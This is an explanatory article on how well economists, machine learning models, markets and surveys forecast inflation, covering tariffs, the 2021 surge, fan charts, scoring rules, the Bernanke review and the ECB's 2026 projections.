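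In April 2025, at the height of the tariff announcements, economists surveyed by the National Association for Business Economics predicted inflation of 3.4% by the end of the year, according to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Consumer prices rose by 2.7% in the year to December, so the forecast was about 0.7 points too high, though tariffs were not the only influence on prices. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, writing for the Belfer Center, notes that tariffs did less damage and drew less retaliation from trading partners in 2025 than many economists had expected.

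The main surprise was how little importers paid in tariffs. Axios' *Why the impact of tariffs may not be what you think* (2026) reports that, in September 2025, economists Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman's calculations put the average tariff implied by official announcements at 27% and the rate the government was collecting at only 14%. Goods already at sea escaped the new rates, and products such as semiconductors were exempt. Many more importers claimed tariff-free treatment under the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and some avoided the tariffs through weak enforcement or evasion.

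*Effects of realized tariff changes on PCE prices peaked in first quarter 2026* (Mau and Smith, 2026) finds an even lower collected tariff rate, which rose from 2.3% in 2024 to 10.9% in October 2025 and ended the year at 9.4%. With the 14% import share, the increase to 9.4% would raise prices by about 1.0%, while an increase to the announced 27% would have raised them by about 3.5%. A forecaster who had the right model but believed the announcements would have predicted far too large a price increase.

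Mau and Smith compared price rises across categories of consumer spending that were more and less exposed to tariffs. They estimate that tariffs added about 0.8 percentage points to core personal consumption expenditures (PCE) inflation in the year to March 2026. The effect had peaked in February at a level consistent with importers' extra costs being passed on to consumers in full. But the tariffs were smaller and came later than the announcements suggested. Estimates based on announced rates attribute more of the inflation in the second half of 2025 to tariffs.

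Tariffs also reduce demand, so it is somewhat uncertain whether their total effect is to raise or lower inflation. Axios describes San Francisco Fed research which found that large tariff increases before the Second World War tended to come with lower inflation and higher unemployment. The researchers caution that American factories now use more imported parts, which makes a rise in inflation more likely today. Mau and Smith's method compares categories, so it cannot detect a fall in demand that lowers all prices equally.

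Forecasters also could not carry the 2025 estimates forward unchanged, because in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for many of the tariffs and the government began to replace them with others.

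## Whether machine learning, markets or surveys forecast inflation better

None of the main alternatives has a record of clearly beating central banks' inflation forecasts one to two years ahead, and nearly all of them missed the start of the 2021 surge. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from how hard inflation is to predict that far ahead. Weaknesses in the models also contribute, because some newer methods did better than a simple rule once inflation began to fall.

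### Machine learning on large datasets

Machine learning fits flexible equations to many variables. A regression tree, for example, sorts past months into groups, such as those with rising oil prices and low unemployment, and predicts the average inflation that followed in the group that matches current conditions. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. In 2021 Marcelo Medeiros and three co-authors reported that random forests using more than a hundred economic series beat standard benchmarks for US inflation up to a year ahead. Their data ended in 2015, so they could not test the method on a surge like the one that began in 2021.

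Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, tested forecasts on British data that include the surge. From the individual shop prices behind the CPI, which give nearly 28 million monthly price changes since 1996, they calculated how many prices changed in each category and by how much. They fed these summaries into gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the last. A second version used a large set of economic series instead, and a third forecast combined both with the benchmark, a statistical model that uses only past inflation. The table shows how much smaller each method's mean absolute error was than the benchmark's, with a minus sign where it was larger.

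| Method | Period | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop prices | 2015-19 | −20% | −13% | −28% |
| Shop prices | 2020-24 | 20% | 2% | 26% |
| Economic series | 2015-19 | −12% | −21% | −7% |
| Economic series | 2020-24 | 1% | −10% | 29% |
| Combination | 2015-19 | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Combination | 2020-24 | 18% | 3% | 27% |

In calm years, machine learning on its own was worse than the simple model at all three horizons. After 2020 the shop-price method did better than the benchmark, though both missed the rise in inflation of 2021-22. Its advantage came in 2023-24, when it predicted a gradual decline while the benchmark predicted that inflation would stay high. The gains at 24 months were large partly because the benchmark's errors jumped at horizons beyond 20 months. Gains at individual horizons are also noisy, and the shop-price method's was 16% at eleven months,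 2% at twelve and 13% at thirteen. These forecasts were for price changes in a single month, so their errors are not comparable with those of forecasts for annual inflation.

American results look better but are doubtful. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, tested four machine learning methods on forecasts from 2007 onwards. Gradient boosting's RMSE was 30% lower than the no-change rule's at six months and 39% lower at twelve. They did not test 24 months. But a random forest with the same inputs lowered the RMSE by only 1% and 11%, and one of twelve comparisons between machine learning and a Phillips curve was significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. One measure of annual inflation in their data is revised by up to 11 percentage points. Real revisions are far smaller, so the series probably mixes price indices with different base years.

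### Models that have already read the answer

A pretrained time-series model learns general patterns from a huge collection of series, then forecasts a new series from its history without being fitted to it. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) compared several such models with an autoregression on 123 US economic series. For the median series, the best models' RMSE was 0.8% lower than the autoregression's at six months and 0.5% lower at twelve, which is almost no gain. The tests stopped at twelve months, and results for inflation may be better or worse than these medians.

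Language models, which learn from text, can also forecast next year's inflation when a researcher gives them recent data. Carriero and colleagues cite research in which such forecasts had smaller squared errors than a survey of professional forecasters at most horizons. But the models' training text often describes the years in the test, so the models may have been trained on the outcomes they were asked to forecast.

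Suppose inflation turns out to be *m* + *e*, where *m* is the best forecast possible at the time and *e* is the effect of everything that happened afterwards. A model that has absorbed a fraction *k* of *e* from its training text predicts *m* + *ke*, so its error is

$$(m + e) - (m + ke) = (1-k)\,e.$$

If *k* is 0.5, having 2022 inflation in its training data makes the model's errors for that year half as large as they would otherwise be. Next year's inflation can't be in the training data, so *k* is zero and the model doesn't have this advantage. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2021 doesn't reliably fix the problem, because nobody can check that it has done so.

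Researchers call this look-ahead bias. A forecast that uses only information available when it was made cannot be correlated with later shocks, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) builds a test on that principle. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two models whose training data end at different dates, to see whether the older one does worse on events that only the newer one's data could cover. The cleanest test is to wait and compare a model's forecasts with actual inflation, but a model trained on text up to mid-2026 will have no 24-month forecasts to check until mid-2028, when newer models will probably have replaced it.

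Time-series models can have the same problem. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements report in *BISTRO* (2026) that their pretrained model anticipated the persistence of the 2021 surge, while standard benchmarks projected a return to average. That would be impressive if no data from the surge entered any stage of the model's training. Carriero and colleagues avoided the problem by first training their model on about ten million artificial series, then adjusting it using simulations from statistical models fitted only to figures available on the forecast date. This also excludes later data revisions, which a forecaster could not have known.

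### Surveys, swaps and prediction markets

Surveys can reflect news that no model includes. In 2007 Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei compared how well surveys, time-series models, Phillips curves and models based on bond yields forecast US inflation a year ahead. The surveys were the most accurate, and households' forecasts were only slightly worse than professionals'. The bond-yield models did poorly.

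Later results are less favorable to professional forecasters. After the pandemic began, American professionals were slightly less accurate than households in the Michigan survey, and outside forecasters in Britain have been no more accurate than the Bank of England.

Financial markets offer a forecast backed by money. In an inflation swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever inflation turns out to be. Swaps of different lengths together give a rate for a particular year. If the one-year swap rate is 4% and the two-year rate is 3% a year, the implied inflation rate for the second year is

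$$\frac{1.03^2}{1.04} - 1 \approx 2.0\%.$$

Bonds give a similar figure, the breakeven rate, which is the yield on an ordinary government bond minus the yield on one whose payments rise with prices. Like oil futures prices, swap and breakeven rates include a risk premium, which pushes them above expected inflation when investors want protection against rising prices. In a panic, investors also prefer ordinary bonds because they are easier to sell, so the breakeven rate falls even if nobody expects lower inflation. British swaps are even harder to interpret because most of them follow the older retail prices index instead of the CPI.

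These premia are too small to explain the forecast error in 2021. At the end of 2020 the five-year US breakeven rate was about 2%, and consumer prices then rose by an average of about 4.5% a year.

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if inflation exceeds 3% in a given month, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Most of these contracts cover the next few monthly releases or the current calendar year, when much of the annual rate is already known. Contracts on inflation two years ahead would tie up traders' money until then, and too little trading happens at that horizon to judge their accuracy.

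### Forecasting 2021 from the 1970s

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, argues that models missed the 2021 rise in inflation more because of the data used to fit them than because of their equations. Most of the data came from decades of low, stable inflation, so every model learned that inflation soon returns to a low average.

He starts from a simple equation for monthly inflation *y*, expressed at an annual rate:

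$$y_t = \alpha + \rho\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The shocks ε are unpredictable, so after the first month each forecast is α plus ρ times the previous one, and the forecasts move towards a long-run rate of α/(1 − ρ). Fitting the model to 1960-2020 gives an α of 0.49 and a ρ of 0.86, so the long-run rate is 3.5%. Fitting it to 1973-80 alone gives 0.83 and 0.90, and the long-run rate is 8.3%. The model fitted to 1973-80 therefore predicts rising inflation even when it starts from the low rate of December 2020.

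Stevanović tried four ways of borrowing from the 1970s:

- Re-estimation fits the equation to 1973-80 only.
- Borrowed errors keep the ordinary forecast but add the errors that the equation made over the twelve months from February 1978.
- Averaged errors do the same with the average error from 96 starting months between 1973 and 1980.
- Oil weighting uses the whole sample but gives more weight to months when oil prices were rising about as fast as in December 2020.

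The table compares them with standard methods. All the forecasts use data up to December 2020, and actual inflation averaged 6.9% over the twelve months of 2021.

| Method | Forecast for 2021 | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary equation, 1960-2020 | 3.5% | +3.4 |
| Re-estimation on 1973-80 | 6.2% | +0.7 |
| Borrowed errors | 6.8% | +0.1 |
| Averaged errors | 5.0% | +1.9 |
| Oil weighting | 7.8% | −0.9 |
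| Equation that switches between two regimes | 3.3% | +3.6 |
| Equation with drifting coefficients | 1.7% | +5.2 |
| Average of five machine learning methods | 3.0% | +3.9 |

The machine learning methods used about 128 economic series but forecast inflation less accurately than the ordinary equation. The adaptive equations failed because they can adjust to a new regime only after it has produced data. The one with drifting coefficients adjusted to the weak inflation of 2020, which moved it in the wrong direction.

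Personal memory may work in a similar way. In February 2021 Americans over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0%. By mid-year the older group expected nearly 6%. But older people had also expected more inflation before 2020, and it didn't come.

Stevanović then asked two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, to forecast 2021 inflation in the role of either an economist who had worked through the 1970s or one who started in the mid-2000s. With data up to the start of 2021, the "experienced" forecasts averaged 3.9% and the "young" ones 2.4%. Both models' training data covered 2021, but he argues that this affects the two roles equally and so cancels out of the difference. The effect may not be equal, because articles about the 2021 surge often mention the 1970s, and the experienced role could make the models draw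 more on them.

As evidence against this, he notes that the gap shrank from 1.5 points in January to 0.4 in October, as it should if both roles were learning from new data. But it shrank only because nine months of the year were already known by October and were identical for both roles. For the three months still to be forecast, the gap was 1.5 points, as large as in January.

### Was the right episode easy to pick?

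Because anyone choosing a historical precedent in 2026 knows that inflation surged in 2021, Stevanović tests other choices. Of 56 alternative windows for re-estimation, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%, so the result does not depend on one pair of dates. The forecasts that use borrowed errors are more sensitive to the starting point. Starting points from late 1977 to early 1979 gave 6-8%, but those in 1974-75 gave negative inflation, because a recession was then pulling inflation down. In the near-perfect 6.8% forecast, large monthly errors happened to offset each other. For June 2021, for example, the forecast was 4.8% and the actual figure was 10.1%.

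The estimates are unstable. The main result for the 1973-80 window is 6.2%, but the sensitivity check, run with different software, gives 7.7% for the same equation and dates. That difference of 1.5 percentage points is larger than the error attributed to the method.

Oil weighting is the method least open to the charge of hindsight, because the data determine which episodes are used, although the economist still chooses oil as the guide. It worked for headline CPI but not for core CPI, where it predicted 2.2% and the actual rate was 5.3%. For the personal consumption price index, it predicted 3.2% and the actual rate was 6.0%. For these last two measures, it barely improved on the ordinary equation.

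A separate test uses the oil shock of 1973 to forecast inflation in 1979, which averaged 12.5%. The ordinary equation predicted 8.0%, while borrowed errors gave 12.9%, re-estimation 9.1% and oil weighting 7.7%. This is useful support for borrowed errors and re-estimation, but everyone already knows that inflation was high in 1979.

The re-estimated equation still needs to be tested on years when a forecaster might have wrongly feared a repeat of the 1970s. If inflation in such a year turned out to be 2%, the equation's forecast of 6.2% would miss by 4.2 percentage points and the ordinary forecast of 3.5% by 1.5. In a year like 2021, the misses are 0.7 and 3.4 points. Judged by squared errors, the re-estimated equation is more accurate on average only if the 1970s analogy is right nearly six times in ten. Oil prices have risen quickly many times since 1980, usually without a surge in inflation,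 so a rule based on oil alone would probably be right less often than that.

Stevanović says that other signals also pointed to the 1970s in December 2020, including a New York Fed index of supply-chain pressure. That index was not available until January 2022, although shipping costs and delivery delays were visible in 2020. He also reports making unusually high forecasts with the same approach in May 2021. This counts against the idea that the approach works only in hindsight, but inflation had already begun to rise by then.

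The forecasts stop after twelve months. Running the published equations for another year gives average inflation for 2022 of about 8% with re-estimation and more than 11% with oil weighting, but prices rose by 6.5%. Re-estimation would still have been closer than the ordinary equation, but it could not have predicted the fall that followed because its forecasts keep rising towards their long-run rate.

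### When averaging forecasts helps

If no single method is reliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. How much this helps depends on whether the forecasters make separate mistakes. Suppose each of *N* forecasts has an error made up of a common part *c*, which all of them share, and an individual part unrelated to anyone else's. With standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>u</sub>, and no average bias, the RMSE of the average forecast is

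$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{N}}.$$

Averaging shrinks the individual part and leaves the common part untouched. The table shows the effect for ten forecasts, with σ<sub>u</sub> at 1 point.

| Common part (points) | One forecast | Average of ten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 47% |
| 3.0 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 5% |

In January 2021 the Blue Chip panel of American forecasters predicted inflation of 2.0% for the year. The ten highest forecasts averaged only 0.8 points more than the ten lowest, so the ten highest were probably around 2.4%. Consumer prices in 2021 averaged 4.7% more than in 2020, which seems to be the measure the panel was forecasting. Even the ten highest forecasts would have been more than two points too low, and a weighted average of forecasts can't lie outside their range.

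Averaging worked better for Chen and colleagues because their three methods failed at different times. Their combination starts with equal weights, then shifts weight away from whichever method has had larger errors. Each method always keeps a little weight, so one that did badly in calm years can regain influence later. In 2020-24 the combination's error was smaller than the benchmark's at every horizon, by 16% on average. The combination also beat a single model given all the inputs, probably because that model fitted more of the noise. However, the weights adjust slowly at long horizons, since the error of a 24-month forecast is known only two years after the forecast is made.

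A forecast based on different historical experience can make an average more accurate even if that forecast is often wrong. Averaging Stevanović's ordinary and 1970s equations gives a forecast of 4.9% for 2021, which is 2.1 points off, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary equation alone. If inflation had been 2%, the average would have been 2.9 points off, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary equation.

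## How to give a probability range and test it

Averaging forecasts still leaves large errors, so forecasters also need to tell readers how wrong the forecast might be. A density forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome. Readers usually see only part of it, such as a 90% range, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Many central banks draw their ranges as a fan chart, in which shaded bands around the central projection widen with the horizon. BIS's *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the 25 central banks it covered published fan charts in 2025.

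### Ranges from past errors

The easiest way to build a range is to assume that future errors will be about as large as past ones. If errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, 68% of them are smaller than one RMSE and 90% are smaller than 1.645 times the RMSE. The US Federal Reserve uses a method developed by the economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, which averages the RMSEs of several private and government forecasters over the previous twenty years. The Fed publishes a range that extends by this average on either side of its projection and should contain the outcome about 70% of the time.

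The result depends heavily on which years supply the errors. The Bank of England's RMSE one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015-19, which gives a 90% range of

$$\pm\,1.645 \times 0.6 \approx \pm\,1.0 \text{ point.}$$

Five years contain only about five separate annual errors, and the standard correction for such a small sample (Student's *t*) widens the range to ±1.2 points. But inflation in late 2022 was 8.2 points above the Bank's forecast from August 2021, which is more than thirteen times the RMSE. Even if the RMSE were 1 point, which is probably closer to the Bank's usual error in quiet times, the miss would have been about eight times the RMSE.

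Errors from the surge cause the opposite problem. The table shows 90% ranges around a 2% forecast, calculated from the Bank's RMSE in three periods.

| Errors from | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2015-19 | 1.0% to 3.0% | 1.0% to 3.0% |
| 2015-25 | −1.9% to 5.9% | −3.4% to 7.4% |
| 2022-25 | −4.1% to 8.1% | −6.1% to 10.1% |

British inflation stayed between −4.1% and 8.1% throughout 1993-2021, so readers learn almost nothing from a one-year range that wide. The range also extends equally far in both directions, although most of the errors behind it were in one direction. Kate Barker, a former MPC member, warns in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of essays compiled by Aikman and Barwell, that very wide fans can give less informed readers the impression that the Bank doesn't know what it is doing.

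A forecaster can allow for both calm and turbulent periods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that next year's error comes from a calm distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and a 10% chance that it comes from a turbulent one with a standard deviation of 3.7. The 90% range is then ±1.3 points, hardly wider than in the calm case. But the 99% range is ±6.1 points, compared with ±1.5 in the calm case, and the chance of missing by 8.2 points or more is about one in 375. A chart that stops at 90% would hide most of this difference. The forecaster has to choose the 10% by judgement, because they can't estimate how often turbulence returns using only data from quiet years.

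The ECB faced this problem after the war on Iran began. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, the bank left fan charts out of its March 2026 projections because its staff thought ranges based on past errors would not reliably show the current uncertainty.

### The Bank of England's fan chart

According to Ben Bernanke's 2024 review for the Bank of England, the Bank's staff based the range in its inflation fan chart on the distribution of forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee could then use its judgement to widen or narrow the range, and to skew it upward if it thought inflation was more likely to be above the central projection than below it.

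The shape is a two-piece normal distribution, as Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*. It joins halves of two normal curves at the most likely value, *m*:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} A\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(x-m)^2}{2\sigma_1^2}\right) & x \le m \\[2ex] A\,\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(x-m)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right) & x > m \end{cases} \qquad A = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

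Here σ<sub>1</sub> sets the spread below *m* and σ<sub>2</sub> the spread above it. If the two differ, the average outcome is no longer the most likely one:

$$\text{mean} = m + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$$

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with σ<sub>1</sub> at 0.8 points and σ<sub>2</sub> at 1.6. The mean is then 2 + 0.80 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Inflation has a two-thirds chance of exceeding 2%, and the 90% range runs from 0.8% to 4.8%.

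The skew therefore matters for interest rates. Richard Barwell, an economist at BNP Paribas Asset Management, argues in his essay that policy should depend on the probability-weighted average of all outcomes. In this example, a central bank that wanted mean inflation of 2% would have to set interest rates so that the most likely outcome was about 1.4%. If the committee misjudges the skew, it will set the wrong interest rate even if its central projection is sound.

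The width of the fans was also hard to judge. Barker helped decide to widen them during the financial crisis, but recalls that, while she was on the committee, it never seemed appropriate to say that uncertainty was lower than usual. The Bank also carried its settings over from one forecast to the next. A committee that widens the fan in bad times and never narrows it will end up with ranges that are too wide.

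Another limitation is that a two-piece normal distribution has only one peak. Suppose inflation will be about 2% if a war ends and about 5% if it continues. The distribution may then peak at 3%, where inflation is unlikely to be.

### Ranges that change with the economy

Some statistical models adjust the range automatically. In Stock and Watson's trend model, the size of the shocks varies over time, which economists call stochastic volatility. A run of large surprises raises the estimated volatility and widens the range, and a quiet period narrows it. However, the model widens the range only after the first surprises, so in early 2021 its range would still have been based mainly on the quiet years.

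Quantile regression can react earlier because it links the range to current conditions. An ordinary regression predicts the average outcome, while a quantile regression predicts a chosen percentile:

$$Q_\tau(\text{inflation}_{t+h}) = \alpha_\tau + \beta_\tau\,x_t$$

Here τ is the percentile, written as a fraction, *h* is the horizon and *x* is an indicator such as the rise in oil prices. To estimate the 95th percentile, the method counts a point of error nineteen times as heavily when inflation is above the line as when it is below, so about 5% of outcomes lie above the best-fitting line. Each percentile has its own coefficients, so a jump in oil prices could add 0.2 points to the median and 1 point to the 95th percentile, stretching the range upwards.

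Economists call the resulting estimates "inflation at risk". *Unknown measures* (Anesti, Garofalo and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Britain and found that higher inflation expectations mainly increase the risk of very high inflation, while more slack in the economy mainly increases the risk of very low inflation. The risk of an extreme outcome sometimes rose before inflation changed direction.

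Aikman and colleagues used data from 1990 to 2024 and five indicators: past inflation, expected inflation, labour market tightness, corporate borrowing conditions and oil prices. They estimate that inflation expectations, oil prices and labour market slack have especially strong effects on the risk of high inflation. Tighter financial conditions at first increase uncertainty in both directions, then shift the risks towards lower inflation. The two studies' results differ on which side of the range slack affects most, possibly because they use different indicators.

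The estimates for high inflation are also the least certain, because British inflation has surged only once since the early 1990s. A 95th percentile estimated with data up to 2024 depends heavily on that one episode.

Professional forecasters' ranges also widen and narrow with conditions. In the ECB's survey, respondents give probabilities for different inflation rates. Vansteenberghe finds that the distance between the inflation they expect and the ECB's 2% target accounts for 70% of the variation in their stated uncertainty. They become less certain as expected inflation rises above the target, but not as it falls below.

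### Checking the range against outcomes

The simplest test of a range is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A 90% range should miss about one outcome in ten. It is too narrow or in the wrong place if it misses far more often, and too wide if it almost never misses.

Coverage tests need a lot of data. A correct 90% range has a 13% chance of missing at least four of twenty independent outcomes, and a 4% chance of missing at least five. An evaluator using the usual 5% threshold would therefore need five misses in twenty, a rate of 25%, to reject a range meant to miss 10% of the time. Two-year forecasts have to be made about two years apart to be independent, so collecting twenty takes about forty years. Dowd, in *Backtesting the RPIX inflation fan charts*, tested the Bank's fan charts for an older price index at nine horizons and had to allow for dependence between overlapping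 forecasts at every horizon beyond the current quarter.

The probability integral transform (PIT) uses more of the forecast than coverage does. For each outcome *y*, it gives the probability that the forecast had assigned to that value or anything lower:

$$z = F(y) = \int_{-\infty}^{y} f(x)\,dx$$

In the two-piece example, the probability of inflation above 4% was 14%, so an outcome of 4% has a *z* of 0.86. If the stated probabilities are right, *z* should fall between 0 and 0.1 a tenth of the time, between 0.1 and 0.2 another tenth, and so on. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the ranges are too narrow, and too many near 0.5 mean they are too wide. If the values cluster only near 1, inflation has been higher than the forecasts implied.

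Both tests measure how often inflation falls in each part of the distribution, but they are largely insensitive to how far outside the range it falls. For a 90% range of 1% to 3%, outcomes of 3.1% and 10% each count as one miss. Their PIT values are also close, with *z* about 0.97 for 3.1% and almost exactly 1 for 10%.

A forecast can also pass both tests without being useful. Someone who ignores current conditions and gives the same long-run distribution every quarter will be well calibrated if that distribution is right. Evaluators therefore also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges are, and resolution, which is how well the stated probabilities separate times when an event happens from times when it doesn't.

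### Scoring the whole distribution

Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number. The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, ln *f*(*y*), and higher is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

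The term **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *x* is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in percentage points, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error. Both rules are "proper", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

The table shows the scores of three distributions centred on 2% for two inflation outcomes, 2.5% (a miss of 0.5 percentage points) and 10.2% (a miss of 8.2 points). The narrow and wide distributions are normal, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 3.7 points. The mixed distribution gives a 90% weight to the narrow one and 10% to the wide one.

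| Distribution | Log score, 2.5% | Log score, 10.2% | CRPS, 2.5% | CRPS, 10.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | −0.8 | −93.8 | 0.30 | 7.9 |
| Wide | −2.2 | −4.7 | 0.89 | 6.1 |
| Mixed | −0.8 | −7.0 | 0.31 | 7.6 |

The log score and CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently. If the ordinary case and the large miss were the only possible outcomes, the wide distribution would have a better average log score than the narrow one if the large miss happened more than once in about sixty forecasts, but a better average CRPS only if it happened more than about once in four. The log score is therefore better for users who most need a warning of possible disaster, but a single quarter can dominate the result. The mixed distribution does almost as well as the narrow one in the ordinary case and avoids the narrow one's extreme log score after the shock.

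### How published ranges have performed

Early tests found that the Bank of England's fan charts were too wide. Barker notes that the economist Ken Wallis criticised them in the early 2000s for bias and for showing too large a range, and that the financial crisis then produced outcomes that were improbable according to the charts. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* later tested the charts' implied probabilities of inflation above target, and its results added to earlier evidence of some limitations.

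Aikman and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for 2004 to early 2025. In preliminary results, the Bank's inflation fans and the quantile regressions both passed calibration tests that covered all horizons together. The GDP fans did less well. The inflation fans could pass despite the errors of 2022 because the tests count those errors as a handful of misses, however large. Two decades also contain only about ten separate two-year periods, so the tests could easily fail to detect a fault.

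Aikman and colleagues also compared the log scores of the inflation fans and the quantile regressions. They made the comparison four times, each time giving extra weight to a different part of the distribution. The table shows the results for the centre and for high inflation. Positive numbers mean the fans did better.

| Quarters ahead | Centre | High inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
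| 4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

The fan charts probably did well at short horizons because the Bank's staff know much more about the next few months than five indicators can show. The charts' advantage in predicting high inflation shrinks as the horizon lengthens and is gone at three years.

In the same study, inflation one month ahead almost always fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles predicted by the quantile regressions. One outcome in five should fall outside that range, so the ranges were too wide, although the researchers present the result as a success.

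In *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Millard (2026) checked the fan charts of Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research against the institute's past forecast errors and found some problems. He concluded that ranges based on past errors are still useful and that forecasters can adjust their width using survey measures of uncertainty, but he found no convincing way to set their skew.

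Surveys of professional forecasters allow a different test, which compares the uncertainty forecasters state with their later errors. If their stated probabilities imply a standard deviation of 0.8 points but their RMSE is 1.2, their 90% ranges will contain only about 73% of outcomes. In a 2014 study of the American survey, the economist Michael Clements found that forecasters were overconfident in this way at horizons of a year or more. At short horizons they overstated their uncertainty, because they did not narrow their ranges enough as the target date approached and much of the year's inflation was already known. A stated range for the year after next therefore deserves more scepticism than one for the next few months.

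### Bernanke's case against fan charts

Bernanke's review recommended that the Bank of England stop publishing fan charts. He accepted past forecast errors as a reasonable starting point, though they don't account for changes in the economy, the forecasting process or the shocks to come. He objected mainly to the committee's adjustments. He found little or no data or quantitative analysis behind the chosen width and skew, so the charts conveyed a false sense of precision.

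The MPC also did not adjust the fan charts for different variables consistently, although a greater risk of high inflation should change the risks to growth and unemployment. Bernanke thought adjusting them consistently would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed also saw little value in the charts as communication, and the media rarely showed them.

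Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England replace its fan charts with a regular section on uncertainty. The section would show the Bank's record of errors, analyse recent ones, describe the balance of risks in words and refer to published scenarios where useful. He also wanted the Bank to stop publishing mean forecasts, because they were calculated using the same width and skew as the fan charts. MNI reported in *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* that the Bank said it would accept all twelve of his recommendations.

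Critics replied that the Bank should have repaired the charts instead. Taylor thinks the idea was sound but the inputs, including the central forecast and the skew, were sometimes wrong. He also thinks the Bank confused statistical probabilities with ad hoc judgements and lacked a separate tool for discussing extreme events. Barwell concedes that the mean is very hard to estimate, but says that trying forces the committee to think about what matters. Scenarios can illustrate a risk, but they can't show where the mean lies unless someone assigns them probabilities.

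Choosing scenarios takes judgement too. Charles Goodhart considers the choice even more ad hoc than the fan chart, because the number of possible scenarios is huge. Coroneo adds that risks the Bank leaves out may also matter for policy, and recommends using scenarios alongside density forecasts. In *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Millard (2026) likewise favours scenarios for specific risks and fan charts for general uncertainty.

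Experiments also cast doubt on the claim that fan charts communicate badly. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of graphic, including ranges and dot plots, on members of the public and experts. People understood fan charts well, and these were the best at conveying both the forecast and its uncertainty. This is compatible with what Bernanke heard in his interviews, since even a chart that people understand does little for the public if newspapers don't print it.

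Bernanke also doubted that the committee's adjustments added any information beyond the record of past errors. The calibration results don't settle this, because a fan built from past errors alone might have passed the same tests. A direct test would compare the scores of the published fans with those of unadjusted ones, but Aikman and colleagues compared the published fans with quantile regressions instead.

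David Aikman, who co-edited the essays, questions how outsiders could hold the Bank accountable for its choice of scenarios. They can check over many years whether inflation fell inside the Bank's fans as often as it should have. But if the Bank publishes a scenario without a probability, later inflation figures cannot show that the Bank misjudged the risk.

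## How to use scenarios when a war or an oil spike dominates

A scenario is a forecast made under a stated alternative assumption, such as a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Scenarios are useful during a war because the outlook then depends on a few events that would lead to very different inflation rates. After the war on Iran began, the ECB and the Bank of England published scenarios without saying how likely each one was. Readers could see how high inflation might go but couldn't tell how seriously to take the worst cases.

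### How the ECB's forecast moved

ECB staff publish a central projection, which they call the baseline, every three months. The table shows their baselines for average euro area inflation in each year.

| Made in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| March 2026 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| June 2026 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

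The forecast for 2026 rose by 1.1 percentage points in six months and then levelled off, while the forecast for 2027 kept rising. The forecast for 2028 stayed close to the 2% target, as forecasts that far ahead usually do.

The headline inflation forecast for 2026 stayed at 3.0% in September only because two revisions cancelled out. Lane's figures show that since June the staff had raised their 2026 forecast for energy inflation by 0.9 points and cut the one for food inflation by 0.7 points. Energy makes up 9% of the basket and food, alcohol and tobacco 19%, so each revision changed the headline forecast by about 0.1 points.

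Annual inflation in the euro area was 2.9% in July, 3.2% in August, 3.8% in September and 4.0% in October, according to Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026). The third-quarter average was 3.3%. In March the staff had forecast 2.8% for that quarter, and in June they forecast 3.4%. The first estimate for November was 3.7%, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026). October and November averaged almost 3.9%, above the staff's September forecast of 3.6% for the fourth quarter.

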